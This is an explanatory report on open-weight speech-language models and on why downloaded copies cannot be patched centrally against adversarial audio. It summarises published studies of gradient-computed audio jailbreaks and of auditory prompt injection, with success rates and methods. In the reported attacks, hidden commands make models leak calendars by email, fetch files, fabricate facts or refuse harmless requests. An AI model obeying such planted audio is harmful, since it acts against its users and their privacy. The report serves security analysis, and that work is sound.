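# Open-weight speech-language models and the difficulty of patching deployed copies against adversarial audio

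## What are open-weight speech-language models?

A speech-language model, which many papers call a "large audio-language model", is a language model that takes audio as input without a separate program first turning the speech into text. It can answer spoken questions, summarise recorded meetings and, if a developer connects it to other software, carry out spoken orders. The model is open-weight if its provider (the organisation that trained it) publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for download, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data is also public. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and a person or organisation that does so is called an operator.

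Attackers can alter a recording so that a speech-language model misbehaves, and if the model's weights are published, they can work out the alteration on their own machines. A provider that learns of the attack can correct the model on its own servers for every user at once, but it cannot correct the copies that other people have downloaded.

### One spoken request, step by step

Suppose someone tells a kitchen device, "Move my dentist appointment to Friday." The microphone delivers a waveform, a long list of numbers that record the sound pressure at successive instants. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, three seconds of talk make 48,000 numbers. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe what follows as functions applied in turn. Slightly simplified:

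$H = Enc(X)$, then $A = Adp(H)$, then $t = Seq(A, E)$

Here $X$ is the waveform. The encoder, $Enc$, is a neural network that condenses the waveform into a much shorter sequence of vectors, each describing a brief stretch of sound. The adapter, $Adp$, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and often shortens the sequence again. The language model, $Seq$, takes the adapter's output and $E$, the vectors for any written text, such as the operator's standing instructions. It then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software picks a token $t$, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

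*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes a speech-language model that combines a ready-made speech encoder called Mimi, an adapter of about 122 million parameters, and a language model that starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Mimi stays frozen during training. According to Arora and colleagues, developers usually take the encoder and the language model from earlier work and train the adapter from scratch, sometimes adjusting the language model along with it.

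The language model therefore comes with safety training designed for text, which only partly covers speech. In *JALMBench*, a benchmark of 12 models, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that harmful questions with no added trick drew harmful answers 21.5% of the time when spoken and 17.0% when typed.

The reply is usually text. If the operator has given the model tools, the reply may instead be a tool call, a short piece of structured text such as the name of a calendar function and a date. The surrounding program, not the model, then carries out the call, for example by moving an appointment. The first Voxtral models from the French company Mistral turned spoken requests into such calls, according to The Decoder's *Mistral unveils Voxtral, an open source speech model*. Some models also produce audio tokens, which a decoder converts into a voice.

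In an older but still common design called a cascade, one program transcribes the speech, a text-only language model answers the transcript, and a third program reads the answer aloud. Ganglani (2026), in *Ollama Voice Assistant*, shows hobbyists how to build one at home from the speech recogniser Whisper, a language model and the voice synthesiser Piper. Companies sell the same design. Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, announced in October 2026, combines a transcription model, a voice model, and software that handles reasoning and tool calls between them.

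Arora and colleagues call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, but it discards everything except the words. Tone of voice, which may be the only sign of sarcasm, never reaches the language model, and recognition errors carry through to the answer. The cascade also adds delay. The model card *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602* describes a recogniser that matches leading offline systems when it runs 480 milliseconds behind the speaker, and the language model still has to generate an answer after that. NVIDIA's *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* (2026) gives about 450 milliseconds as the full turn-taking delay of NemotronLabs VoiceChat, which is a single model. Both figures come from the developers and measure different things, so the comparison is rough.

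The cascade has one practical security advantage. Its language model receives only words, so the operator can log the transcript, search it or show it to the user before the system acts on it. A speech-language model has no such checkpoint. An operator can run a transcriber beside it, but the two may not extract the same words from altered sound. The cascade can still be attacked through its speech recogniser. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that conventional attacks with altered audio mostly targeted speech recognisers and sound classifiers.

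### Vectors, tokens or both

The model in the kitchen example passes continuous vectors from the encoder to the language model, which Chen and colleagues call the continuous-feature design. Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN use this design. Discrete-token models, such as GLM-4-Voice and SpeechGPT, add a rounding step. They compare each vector with a learned list of standard sounds, called the codebook, and pass on only the number of the closest entry. The language model's vocabulary has extra entries for these numbers, so the model handles a stretch of sound much as it handles a word. A hybrid design gives the language model the token's vector combined with the unrounded features.

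Rounding continuous audio features to discrete tokens loses detail. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) compared the two kinds of input under the same conditions on tasks including speech recognition, translation and emotion recognition. Continuous features generally did better, by a margin that varied with the task.

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) explains that the choice also determines whether waveform-level or token-level attacks are feasible. Rounding makes an attack harder to compute because a slight change in the sound usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes would help. Rounding doesn't rule out such attacks, though, since Chen and colleagues found a way to estimate the missing information.

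Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete tokens may also preserve more of the safety training done on text. The evidence is thin because their sample included only three models of that design, and two of them, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, performed poorly on audio in general. Those two may have failed to answer harmful requests simply because they didn't understand them.

One recent model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, has no encoder. According to Google DeepMind's model card, it projects the raw waveform into the language model through lightweight linear layers. This is still the continuous design, but the language model has to learn to do what the encoder would have done.

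### What a download contains

A weight file stores the numbers adjusted during training, along with labels showing which part of the network each block of numbers belongs to. skit-ai's *speechllm-1.5B*, a small model from 2024, is typical. It has two weight files of 4.97 GB and 837 MB, in the safetensors format, and a 515-byte configuration file. The total size is about right for 1.45 billion numbers at four bytes each. To run such a model, the operator loads the files into freely available software. Google DeepMind's instructions for Gemma 4 need only a few lines of Python. The copy then runs without a connection to the provider. Safetensors files contain only data, not programs, so they cannot check for a newer version.

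People also alter the files and publish the result, which is called a derivative. *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-ONNX-Vulkan* (2026), for example, is a third party's compressed version of a model by the American company Liquid AI, made to fit the Steam Deck, a handheld games console. The third party built it from one exact revision of the official release.

The user of a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, receives none of this. She gets an internet address and a key, sends audio, and gets speech or text back. ENTER.CO's *Grok Voice 3.0 ya está disponible para desarrolladores* reports that xAI released a new version of its voice model on 14 October 2026, and that every application that asked for "grok-voice-latest" moved to it automatically. IT之家's *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* confirms that those applications needed no modification. This is a central update, in which the provider makes one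 change and it takes effect for everyone. Developers who had fixed their applications to version 2.0 did not move, but xAI has deprecated that version and recommends that they switch. They can stay on it only as long as xAI keeps it running.

The provider of a closed model normally hosts it and keeps the weights private. But a vendor can also install a closed model on a device, so a model that runs locally isn't necessarily open-weight. Dessa, a voice model by the payments company Block, runs on a MacBook, but Block had published no weights when it previewed the model in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Jack Dorsey’s Block unveils new voice AI model* (2026). Business News This Week's *Kardome introduces a full-stack, on-device voice AI platform* (2026) describes a supplier of a speech recogniser and a small language model that manufacturers build into products such as robot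 vacuums.

In such cases the vendor chooses the model file on the device and can replace it through whatever update channel the product has, and outsiders cannot study the weights without extracting them first. If the model on the same device is open-weight, anyone can study the weights without extracting them, and the vendor can replace the file only if somebody still maintains the product.

Voxtral 3 falls in between. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) reported that it was not available on Hugging Face, the main public site for model downloads, unlike earlier Voxtral models. Mistral does offer it for deployment on a customer's own infrastructure, in which case the customer would hold a local copy.

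### The models of 2026 and why people run them

Open-weight speech-language models range from ones that fit on a phone to ones that need a server or a large workstation. Three versions of Gemma 4 accept audio, in clips of up to 30 seconds. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, the two smaller ones, E2B and E4B, run offline on phones, the Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, while the 12B version suits consumer graphics cards. *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*, a third-party re-upload by huggingworld, packages E2B for Android, iOS, desktop computers and the web.

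Liquid AI's model, described in the card *LFM2.5 Audio 1.5B*, is even smaller and can reply in speech. OpenMOSS's *MOSS-Audio* (2026), released in April, analyses music and background noise as well as speech. NVIDIA released VoiceChat in July for research only. It can listen while it talks and can call tools. Salesforce Sovereign Intelligence's *SOV-Omni-1-Mini* and *SpeechLMM v2.0 XL 30B* (2026) are at the large end of the range. The latter is derived from Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni.

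| Model | Parameters | Output | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LFM2.5 Audio 1.5B* | 1.2 billion in the language model, 115 million in the encoder | text, speech | about 3 GB |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion (2.3 billion "effective") | text, tool calls | about 10 GB |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion (4.5 billion "effective") | text, tool calls | about 16 GB |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 12B | 11.95 billion | text, tool calls | about 24 GB |
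| OpenMOSS, MOSS-Audio | 4 or 8 billion | text | about 8 or 16 GB |
| NVIDIA, NemotronLabs VoiceChat | 11 billion | speech, tool calls | about 22 GB |
| *SpeechLMM v2.0 XL 30B* | 30 billion | text, speech | about 60 GB |
| Salesforce Sovereign Intelligence, SOV-Omni-1-Mini | 31 billion | text, tool calls | about 62 GB |

The last column is calculated at two bytes per parameter and leaves out working memory. The sizes in model names can also be misleading. The card *Voxtral Mini 1.0 (3B)* lists a requirement of about 9.5 GB, while the name would suggest 6 GB. Compression to four bits per parameter cuts the figures to roughly a quarter, which makes the smaller models small enough to run on a phone.

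Providers of local models most often cite privacy as the reason to use them. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 2* recommends an open-weight recogniser for "privacy-first applications", and Liquid AI's *LFM2-Audio* describes agents "that run privately and in real time on your own devices". Grok Voice costs 8 US cents a minute, whereas a local model costs little beyond electricity once the hardware is in place. A local model also avoids network delay and keeps working when the network fails. Most of these arguments come from sellers, but they are plausible. The privacy has a drawback, though, because a provider that never receives the audio cannot notice an attack in it.

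### Adversarial audio

Adversarial audio is audio that someone has deliberately altered or composed to make a model behave as they want. An audio jailbreak is meant to elicit content that the provider trained the model to refuse. The attacker is usually the user and controls the whole input, including any typed text. They may have a synthetic voice read out a jailbreak that works in text. They may also edit the sound, as in one method from the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, which makes 600 variations of each harmful recording, or use an algorithm to search for the most effective alteration.

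In auditory prompt injection the attacker is a third party, and the aim is to make the model act against its user's wishes. He can alter only a recording that will later reach the model, perhaps a video that the user asks it to summarise or his own microphone feed in an online meeting. He neither sees nor controls what the user asks. Chen and colleagues state his problem formally. Given a harmless recording $x_d$, he needs an altered version $x'_d$ such that

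$Behavior(M(x'_d, x_c)) = B$ and $Similarity(x'_d, x_d) > \delta$

where $M$ is the model, $x_c$ the user's unknown request, $B$ the misbehaviour he wants, and $\delta$ the degree of likeness below which a listener might notice. The attack has to work whatever the user happens to say, and it has to stay quiet while doing so. That is a good deal harder than a jailbreak, but it is feasible: their own method, which disguises the alteration as natural reverberation, succeeded on average in 79% to 96% of attempts, depending on the misbehaviour.

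Injection is possible because a speech-language model receives spoken instructions and recordings for analysis through the same audio channel. Training a model to refuse harmful content does not help much, since the output may look acceptable. For example, sending an email does not violate a content policy, even if the attacker chose the recipient.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters to compute which small change to each number in the waveform would make the desired output more likely, applies the changes and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and works by trial and error. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access. Chen and colleagues assume this access, and justify it by the number of providers that publish their models or closely related ones.

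### Who wants the fix

The provider, operator, user and third party can all be different, but one person or organization can also fill several of these roles. A hobbyist who talks to a model on her own laptop is both operator and user. A clinic that runs a telephone agent is the operator, and its callers are the users. Whether a fix can help depends mostly on the operator.

An operator who wants harmful output does not need adversarial audio. Because they have the weights, they can rewrite the system prompt or retrain the model until it stops refusing. They also decide whether to use filters. Google DeepMind, for example, tested Gemma 4 without safety filters and encourages developers to add their own safeguards. If the provider publishes a corrected version, the operator can keep using the old one, and delivering fixes more effectively will not change this. Such operators are relevant to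 the decision to release weights, but they should not count as evidence about patching.

An operator under attack from a third party is in a quite different position. Chen and colleagues give the example of self-hosted agents that fetch audio from web pages and chat messages by themselves, with nobody listening. The operator of such an agent has every reason to install a patch, but may never learn that one exists, or may run a derivative model for which nobody has made one.

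Like an injection, a jailbreak can happen against the operator's wishes. In Mistral's demonstration of Voxtral 3, an agent looks up a caller's medical referral and books the appointment. If a caller jailbroke a similar agent to make it read out another patient's referral, the attacker would be the agent's user, and the clinic operating it would want a fix as much as any victim of an injection.

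## How do published weights help an attacker?

An attacker who wants to trick a clinic's telephone agent, or hide a command in a video's soundtrack, has to find a sound that produces a particular reply. With the weights, the attacker can calculate that sound instead of guessing, and can test it unobserved on an identical copy of the model as often as they like. Calculation matters most for hidden commands, because guessing also works quite well for jailbreaks.

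### The calculation

The attacker starts by choosing the reply he wants, such as a sentence that agrees to a forbidden request. He then looks for an altered recording that makes this reply likely and still sounds much like the original. Chen and colleagues write the problem as follows, with the notation slightly adapted:

$\min_{x'_d} L(M(x'_d, x_c), r)$, subject to $\|x'_d - x_d\|_p < \epsilon$

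As before, $x_d$ is the original recording, $x'_d$ the altered one, $x_c$ the user's request and $M$ the model. The new symbol $r$ is the target response. The loss, $L$, is large when the model gives the target response a low probability. It is usually the cross-entropy, which adds up $-\ln p$ over the tokens of the target, where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 90% adds 0.1.

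The condition on the right keeps the alteration small. $\|x'_d - x_d\|_p$ is the size of the difference between the two recordings, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker allows. The subscript $p$ (unrelated to the probability) determines how size is measured. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any single number in the waveform. With $p = 2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which reflects their total energy.

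A jailbreak usually targets only the opening of a reply, because a model that starts by agreeing to a request tends to go on to comply. It doesn't always do so, which complicates the measurements below.

To reduce the loss, the attacker needs its gradient, meaning a list that tells him, for each number in the waveform, how much the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. In the earlier kitchen example the waveform $X$ passed through the encoder to give $H$, and through the adapter to give $A$, which went into the language model. The chain rule of calculus splits the gradient along the same path:

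$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} \cdot \frac{\partial A}{\partial H} \cdot \frac{\partial H}{\partial X}$

The three factors depend on the weights of the language model, the adapter and the encoder, respectively. Anyone who has the weights can compute all three in a single backward pass through the network, using standard machine-learning software. Training uses the same procedure but changes the weights instead of the input.

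An attacker without the weights has to estimate the gradient by querying the model. The crudest way is to change one audio sample at a time and measure how the output changes. Fifteen seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contain 240,000 samples, so a single step would take about 240,000 queries. Better estimators need far fewer queries but give noisier estimates. They also need some measure of how close each attempt came to the attacker's target, which a service that returns only a finished reply doesn't provide.

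### Why sound leaves more room than text

Text attacks can use gradients too, but the attacker has to replace whole tokens, and a reader can see the result. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPIRIT* that text limits the attacker to a finite set of token or character changes, while sound is continuous and high-dimensional.

The number of dimensions matters because small changes add up. If the attacker shifts every number in the waveform by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction that lowers the loss, the total reduction is roughly

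$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th number. If he chose the directions at random, most of the effects would cancel. Suppose for simplicity that all the numbers matter equally. The calculated changes then add up in proportion to $n$, the count of numbers, and random ones typically only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. For three seconds of speech, $n$ is 48,000 and the calculated alteration has about 219 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. The approximation holds only for very small changes, but it shows why a model that copes well with a bad telephone line may still fail against a faint, calculated hiss.

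In discrete-token models, the rounding step interrupts the chain of gradients because its own gradient is zero almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues instead compute the gradient using a weighted blend of codebook entries, which changes smoothly and so gives a usable direction. The model still receives a single entry.

### Calculated noise against random noise

Djanibekov and colleagues tested how much the calculation adds. They took 246 English questions that a model should refuse, on subjects such as explosives, drugs, hacking and suicide, and used speech synthesisers to record them in three voices. For each recording, they computed an alteration that pushed the model towards a short sentence of agreement. They attacked two open-weight models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, which have different language models but both use the encoder from OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser.

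The attack succeeded on average in 79.47% of cases on Qwen2-Audio and 91.69% on LLaMA-Omni. The unaltered recordings never succeeded, and neither did typed versions of the questions on the underlying text models. Adding random noise to the speech also left the success rate at 0% for both models. That noise was loud enough to matter, since white noise of the same nominal level made Qwen2-Audio get more than a quarter of the words wrong in a separate test on clear read speech. The attack therefore depended on the shape of the alteration rather than on making the speech harder to understand.

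The average success rate on Qwen2-Audio varied somewhat with the voice, from 76% for the male voice to 82% for one of the two female voices. The subject of the question mattered more. With that female voice, questions about bombs succeeded every time on both models, while questions about killing someone succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen2-Audio.

These percentages overstate the harm, though. Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model answered affirmatively, and they acknowledge that both models sometimes gave the answer and then added a refusal. Attacks succeeded more often on LLaMA-Omni, but its answers tended to be less useful and less harmful.

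The 0% baseline may not hold for other questions either. Peng and colleagues used a benchmark with a different set of 246 harmful questions and found that asking them aloud, without any trick, drew harmful answers from LLaMA-Omni 58.9% of the time and from Qwen2-Audio 7.3% of the time. Their scoring also differed, since they had GPT-4o rate the answers on a five-point scale rather than looking for agreement. The gain from calculated noise is therefore large for Qwen2-Audio on either baseline, but for LLaMA-Omni it could be anything from moderate to very large.

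### Orders hidden in an echo

In these jailbreaks the attacker supplied the whole input and therefore knew all of it. AudioHijack, the injection method of Chen and colleagues, requires the model's architecture and parameters but no knowledge of the user's request.

The method makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker chose, such as a statement that it will now email the user's calendar to some address. The model then treats these words much like an instruction from the user and continues accordingly. Because the attack targets the model's output, it also works against models that can analyse recordings but don't follow spoken instructions.

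The attacker doesn't know what the user will request, so Chen and colleagues optimise the recording against many sample requests at once to keep the alteration from depending on any one of them. They also reward alterations that draw the model's attention, meaning the weights it assigns to earlier parts of its input when it produces the next token. In failed attacks, most of that weight had gone to the user's request. On Voxtral-Mini, alterations optimised for a single request worked on unseen requests 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour and on whether drawing attention was also rewarded. With many requests, the rate was always above 77%.

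The main test covered 13 locally run models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Nine used continuous features, three used discrete tokens and one was a hybrid. For each model and target response, Chen and colleagues tried the finished recording on 100 user requests not used to make it, some typed and some spoken by real people. The targets included false claims that the audio was empty, refusals of harmless requests, fabricated facts, phishing links and a change of persona. Three other language models judged the replies and found the intended misbehaviour in 84% to 94% of attempts on average, depending on its type. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni resisted fabricated facts slightly better than the rest because they sometimes corrected the false statement later in the same reply.

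The 79% to 96% range given earlier comes from a separate test of tool misuse on the three models that could call tools. In that test, an attack succeeded only if the model made the right tool call, with valid syntax and the right arguments.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, target written as a tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Web search, target written as a sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
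| File download, target written as a tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| File download, target written as a sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The action in the last row is the most worrying, since it sends private data to a stranger. This row also has the best result for the defender. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which stopped the attack, though nobody had added this behaviour as a defence. The same attack nearly always succeeded on the other two models.

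AudioHijack did badly only on SpeechGPT, where its success rates were 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's small audio vocabulary. SpeechGPT rounds each stretch of sound to one of 1,000 tokens, while the other two discrete models, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, have more than 16,300 each. A smaller, coarser vocabulary leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs, and a quiet change to the audio is less likely to produce a useful one.

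The explanation is plausible, but a small vocabulary doesn't make a model safe. Peng and colleagues ran a white-box jailbreak called AdvWave on SpeechGPT and succeeded 72.4% of the time, after switching off the part of the method that keeps the alteration inconspicuous. A coarse codebook may therefore force an attacker to make more noticeable changes to the audio without stopping the attack. That would help somewhat against injection but very little against a jailbreak by the user.

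### How quiet is it?

For speech recordings, Chen and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.27 decibels. The ratio compares the power $P$ of the sound with the power of the alteration:

$10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{sound}}{P_{alteration}} = 29.27$, so $\frac{P_{sound}}{P_{alteration}} = 10^{2.927} \approx 845$

The alteration has about 1/845 of the sound's power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the alteration's amplitude is about 1/29, or 3.4%, of the sound's.

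That difference is small, but Chen and colleagues measured it from a copy of the original recording to which they had added ordinary reverberation, the blurred echo of a room. AudioHijack shapes its alteration to resemble reverberation, so the 29.27 decibels leave out the echo itself. The figure therefore shows that the attack sounds close to an innocent recording made in an echoing room. Somebody who knew the original would notice that the room had changed. Most people who ask an assistant to summarise a video have never heard another version, so the choice of reference is reasonable for them.

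The claim that users won't notice also rests entirely on computed measures, since the experiments involved no human subjects. The altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived speech quality with a maximum of around 4.5, while an older method that adds noise directly scored 2.23. This is a clear improvement but still below the maximum, and a listening test would have been more convincing.

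The attack is also less reliable when the attacker can alter only a few seconds of sound. With 7.5 seconds altered, the success rate on Voxtral-Mini fell as low as 63% for some misbehaviours, and with 10 seconds it was at least 75%. The same length of altered sound works less often in a longer recording. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the attack worked 97% of the time on Gemma-3n, the smallest model in the study. In a ten-minute clip it worked 58% of the time, and doubling the altered stretch raised the rate to 89%.

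The computation took between 32 and 107 minutes on two data-centre graphics cards. An attacker has to do this only once for each recording, and can then use the file against anyone who runs the same model.

### One alteration for many requests

A jailbreaker also benefits from an alteration that he can reuse. Djanibekov and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, *"I am bad"* (2025), with alterations that get past a model's safety training across different prompts, tasks and recordings. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, a different team from the one behind AudioHijack, give more detail on how such reuse works. They replace the loss for one prompt with an average over several:

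$\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(M(x_k + \delta), r_k)$

Here $\delta$ is the single alteration, $K$ is the number of sample prompts, $x_k$ is one of those prompts, and $r_k$ is the response the attacker wants to it. On Qwen-Audio, the resulting alteration worked on at least 73% of prompts not used to calculate it.

The paper also studies a third party who can't alter the user's recording but plays a sound after she finishes speaking, which the model receives as the end of her request. A sound calculated for one request worked on almost no others, but averaging over five requests solved the problem. This agrees with AudioHijack's result on single requests. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will say therefore has to do more work, but only on his own computer.

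When the third party knows the request in advance, his attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time, but its target was one fixed sentence, a rude refusal to answer. Chen, Song and colleagues think this is easier than a jailbreak because the model only has to produce a set phrase and safety training rarely covers such phrases. The attack makes an assistant useless and unpleasant, but it doesn't show that the same sound could extract a patient's records.

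### Are the exact weights necessary?

AudioJailbreak also gives the clearest measurement of how much having a particular model's weights helps an attacker. Chen, Song and colleagues computed jailbreaks on each of eight models and played them to the others. They tried every prompt ten times, because some models' answers are partly random, and reported both the share of attempts that worked and the share of prompts that worked at least once.

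Jailbreaks computed with Qwen2-Audio's own weights succeeded against it in 83.6% of attempts, and 90% of prompts worked at least once. Jailbreaks computed on any of seven other models succeeded against Qwen2-Audio in at most 1.8% of attempts, and at most 4% of prompts worked. The attacks differed only in whether the attacker had access to Qwen2-Audio's weights.

Other targets resisted transfer less than Qwen2-Audio did. The team suggests that Qwen2-Audio resists because Alibaba trained it on private data, but this is a guess. On Mini-Omni, attacks made with another model worked at least once for 35% to 57.5% of prompts, although only 11% to 20% of single attempts succeeded. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-Audio refused every transferred request for harmful content, but it produced the rude refusal at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of prompts, depending on the model used to make the attack.

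An attacker who has the target model's exact weights can expect the attack to work, while one who has only an unrelated model's weights can't rely on it. Success is more likely if the two models share components, and some AudioHijack recordings did work on hosted agents built from related models. An operator who runs an official release unchanged is the easiest to attack, because the attacker can practise on the same file. A derivative may differ enough to make the attack fail, but none of these experiments tested how much fine-tuning or compression that would take.

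### Jailbreaks that need no weights

However, in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, the strongest of eight attacks didn't use the weights. It was the black-box form of AdvWave, in which a second language model reads the target's refusal, rewrites the request, has a synthesiser speak the new version and tries again, for up to 30 rounds. This form succeeded in 96.2% of cases, averaged over 12 models. The white-box form, which uses the weights to compute gradients, averaged 81.2% on the three models where the team ran it. On SpeechGPT, where both figures are available, the black-box form succeeded in 83.3% of cases and the white-box form in 72.4%.

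An even simpler attack, called PAP, prepares 40 persuasive versions of each request in advance and has them read aloud. The table compares PAP with plain spoken requests and with the white-box form of AdvWave.

| Model | Plain spoken request | Best of 40 persuasive versions | White-box AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 93.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 93.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 94.7% | 88.2% |
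| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 82.9% | weights unpublished |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 83.7% | weights unpublished |

Part of this success comes from how Peng and colleagues score an attack, which they count as successful if any of the 40 versions gets through. If each version had only a 5% chance and the chances were independent, at least one would work $1 - 0.95^{40}$ of the time, or 87%. This is a fair measure for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one answer, but it can't be compared with a success rate per attempt. Best-of-N, which tries 600 edited variations of each recording, benefits from the same rule and reached 98.8% on SALMONN and 81.3% on SpeechGPT.

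Chen, Song and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about text jailbreaks read aloud. They converted five well-known ones into speech and found an average success rate of 9.1% on models that take audio directly, compared with 42.7% for the typed versions on text models. Many of the spoken prompts, such as elaborate role-plays, ran past the 30 seconds of audio that a number of encoders accept. One of the five jailbreaks also added strings of symbols that no synthesiser can pronounce. The persuasive requests in PAP avoid this pronunciation problem because they are ordinary sentences. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to, since both are consistent with only some text jailbreaks still working when spoken.

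The table also shows that a model's refusal of plain harmful requests says little about how well it resists gradient-based attacks. Qwen2-Audio refuses such requests almost as reliably as the closed models, and Peng and colleagues found that it handles spoken and typed ones about equally well. LLaMA-Omni, which has the same type of encoder, accepted 9.6% of typed harmful requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, so Alibaba evidently did better at carrying safety training over to speech. Yet gradient-based attacks succeeded against Qwen2-Audio 82.9% of the time, not far below the rate for LLaMA-Omni.

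Published weights let an attacker develop a jailbreak in private and with fewer queries, but he can often get the same answer without the weights by talking to the model for a few minutes. The black-box form of AdvWave needed 4.3 rounds on average.

For injection, having the weights is still a considerable advantage. The third party usually gets one attempt, and he can't adjust his wording after a refusal because he never receives the refusal. A persuasive speech in the middle of a video would also give him away, so he needs a quiet sound that works the first time. The only method here that reliably produces one depends on gradients. Chen and colleagues list a gradient-free version as future work. If somebody develops it, the advantage of having the weights will shrink for injection as well.

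### What happens through a loudspeaker

AudioHijack fed its recordings to the models as files. This covers a self-hosted agent that downloads a voice message, a user who uploads a podcast, and probably some online meetings, though meeting software compresses and filters the sound. It doesn't cover a smart speaker picking up sound from a television. Chen and colleagues say they tested standalone models and a few simple voice agents, and left phones, speakers and other integrated devices for later.

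An alteration that relies on 240,000 small changes lining up can easily lose its effect when played through the air. The loudspeaker distorts the sound, walls reflect delayed copies of it, and the microphone picks up everything else in the room. AudioHijack's alterations resemble reverberation in order to deceive listeners, but nobody has shown that this resemblance helps them work in a real room, which would add a second echo that the calculation had not allowed for.

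Chen, Song and colleagues did test playback. They averaged the loss over many simulated rooms, as with many prompts, so that the alteration would not depend on one set of echoes. They then ran a test in a real room of 10 by 4 metres, with an air conditioner, a ticking clock, traffic and murmured conversation outside. One loudspeaker played the user's question, and a commercial smart speaker played the attack as soon as the question ended. An iPhone recorded both.

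The third-party attack never worked on Qwen-Audio without the simulated rooms, even though the team had put no limit on its loudness. With them, it worked on all eight models the team tried, but less well as the loudspeakers moved away from the phone.

| Distance to the microphone | Single attempts that worked | Prompts that worked at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
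| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

The middle column better indicates what would happen in a kitchen, where the attacker may get one chance. Loudspeaker position also mattered. At one metre on Qwen-Audio, all prompts worked at least once when the two loudspeakers were on opposite sides of the phone, but only 70% did when they were on the same side.

These results show that an attack can still work after the sound travels through a few metres of air, but not that a stranger could carry it out unnoticed. The team tested the undisguised version of the attack, in which a voice audibly tells the model to ignore its previous instruction, so anybody in the room would have heard it. The target was again the rude refusal. The same paper also includes disguised versions. In a study with 30 listeners, 90% of judgements on those built from music or sound effects were that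 the clip contained no instruction, but the team did not include these clips in the loudspeaker test.

Moreover, the phone in the playback test served only as a microphone. A finished smart speaker may cancel echoes, suppress noise, ignore a second voice or wait for a wake word. Each of these could weaken the attack, though some might make no difference. The test is preliminary evidence about real products, and an operator would need to test her own device before drawing conclusions about it.

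### Old models and new ones

Most of the models in these experiments already have successors. Gemma 4 follows Google's Gemma-3n, Qwen3-Omni follows Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, and Voxtral 3 follows Mistral's first Voxtral models. SpeechGPT, SALMONN and LLaMA-Omni are older research models that few people would choose for a new product. None of the four studies tested Gemma 4, Qwen3-Omni, MOSS-Audio, NemotronLabs VoiceChat or the LFM2.5 audio model, so the percentages above may not apply to them.

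The method should carry over to the newer models more easily than the measured results, because it needs only a path from the waveform to the output along which the attacker can compute or estimate a gradient, and the newer models still have one. The path is even shorter in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has no encoder. Only testing could show whether the attack would succeed as often or need louder alterations.

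The studies include a few older models alongside their successors. AudioHijack covered Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, as well as Llama-Omni and Llama-Omni2. Chen and colleagues name SpeechGPT as the only exception to AudioHijack's high success rate. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, VITA-1.0 gave harmful answers to 41.5% of plain spoken requests and VITA-1.5 to 14.6%. On the 40 persuasive versions, the rate fell only from 91.1% to 88.6%.

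## What can a hosted speech service do about an attack?

A company that hosts a speech-language model receives every recording its customers send and controls the copy of the model that processes those recordings. When the company learns of an attack, it can study the recording, add a filter, train a better model and eventually switch off the old one.

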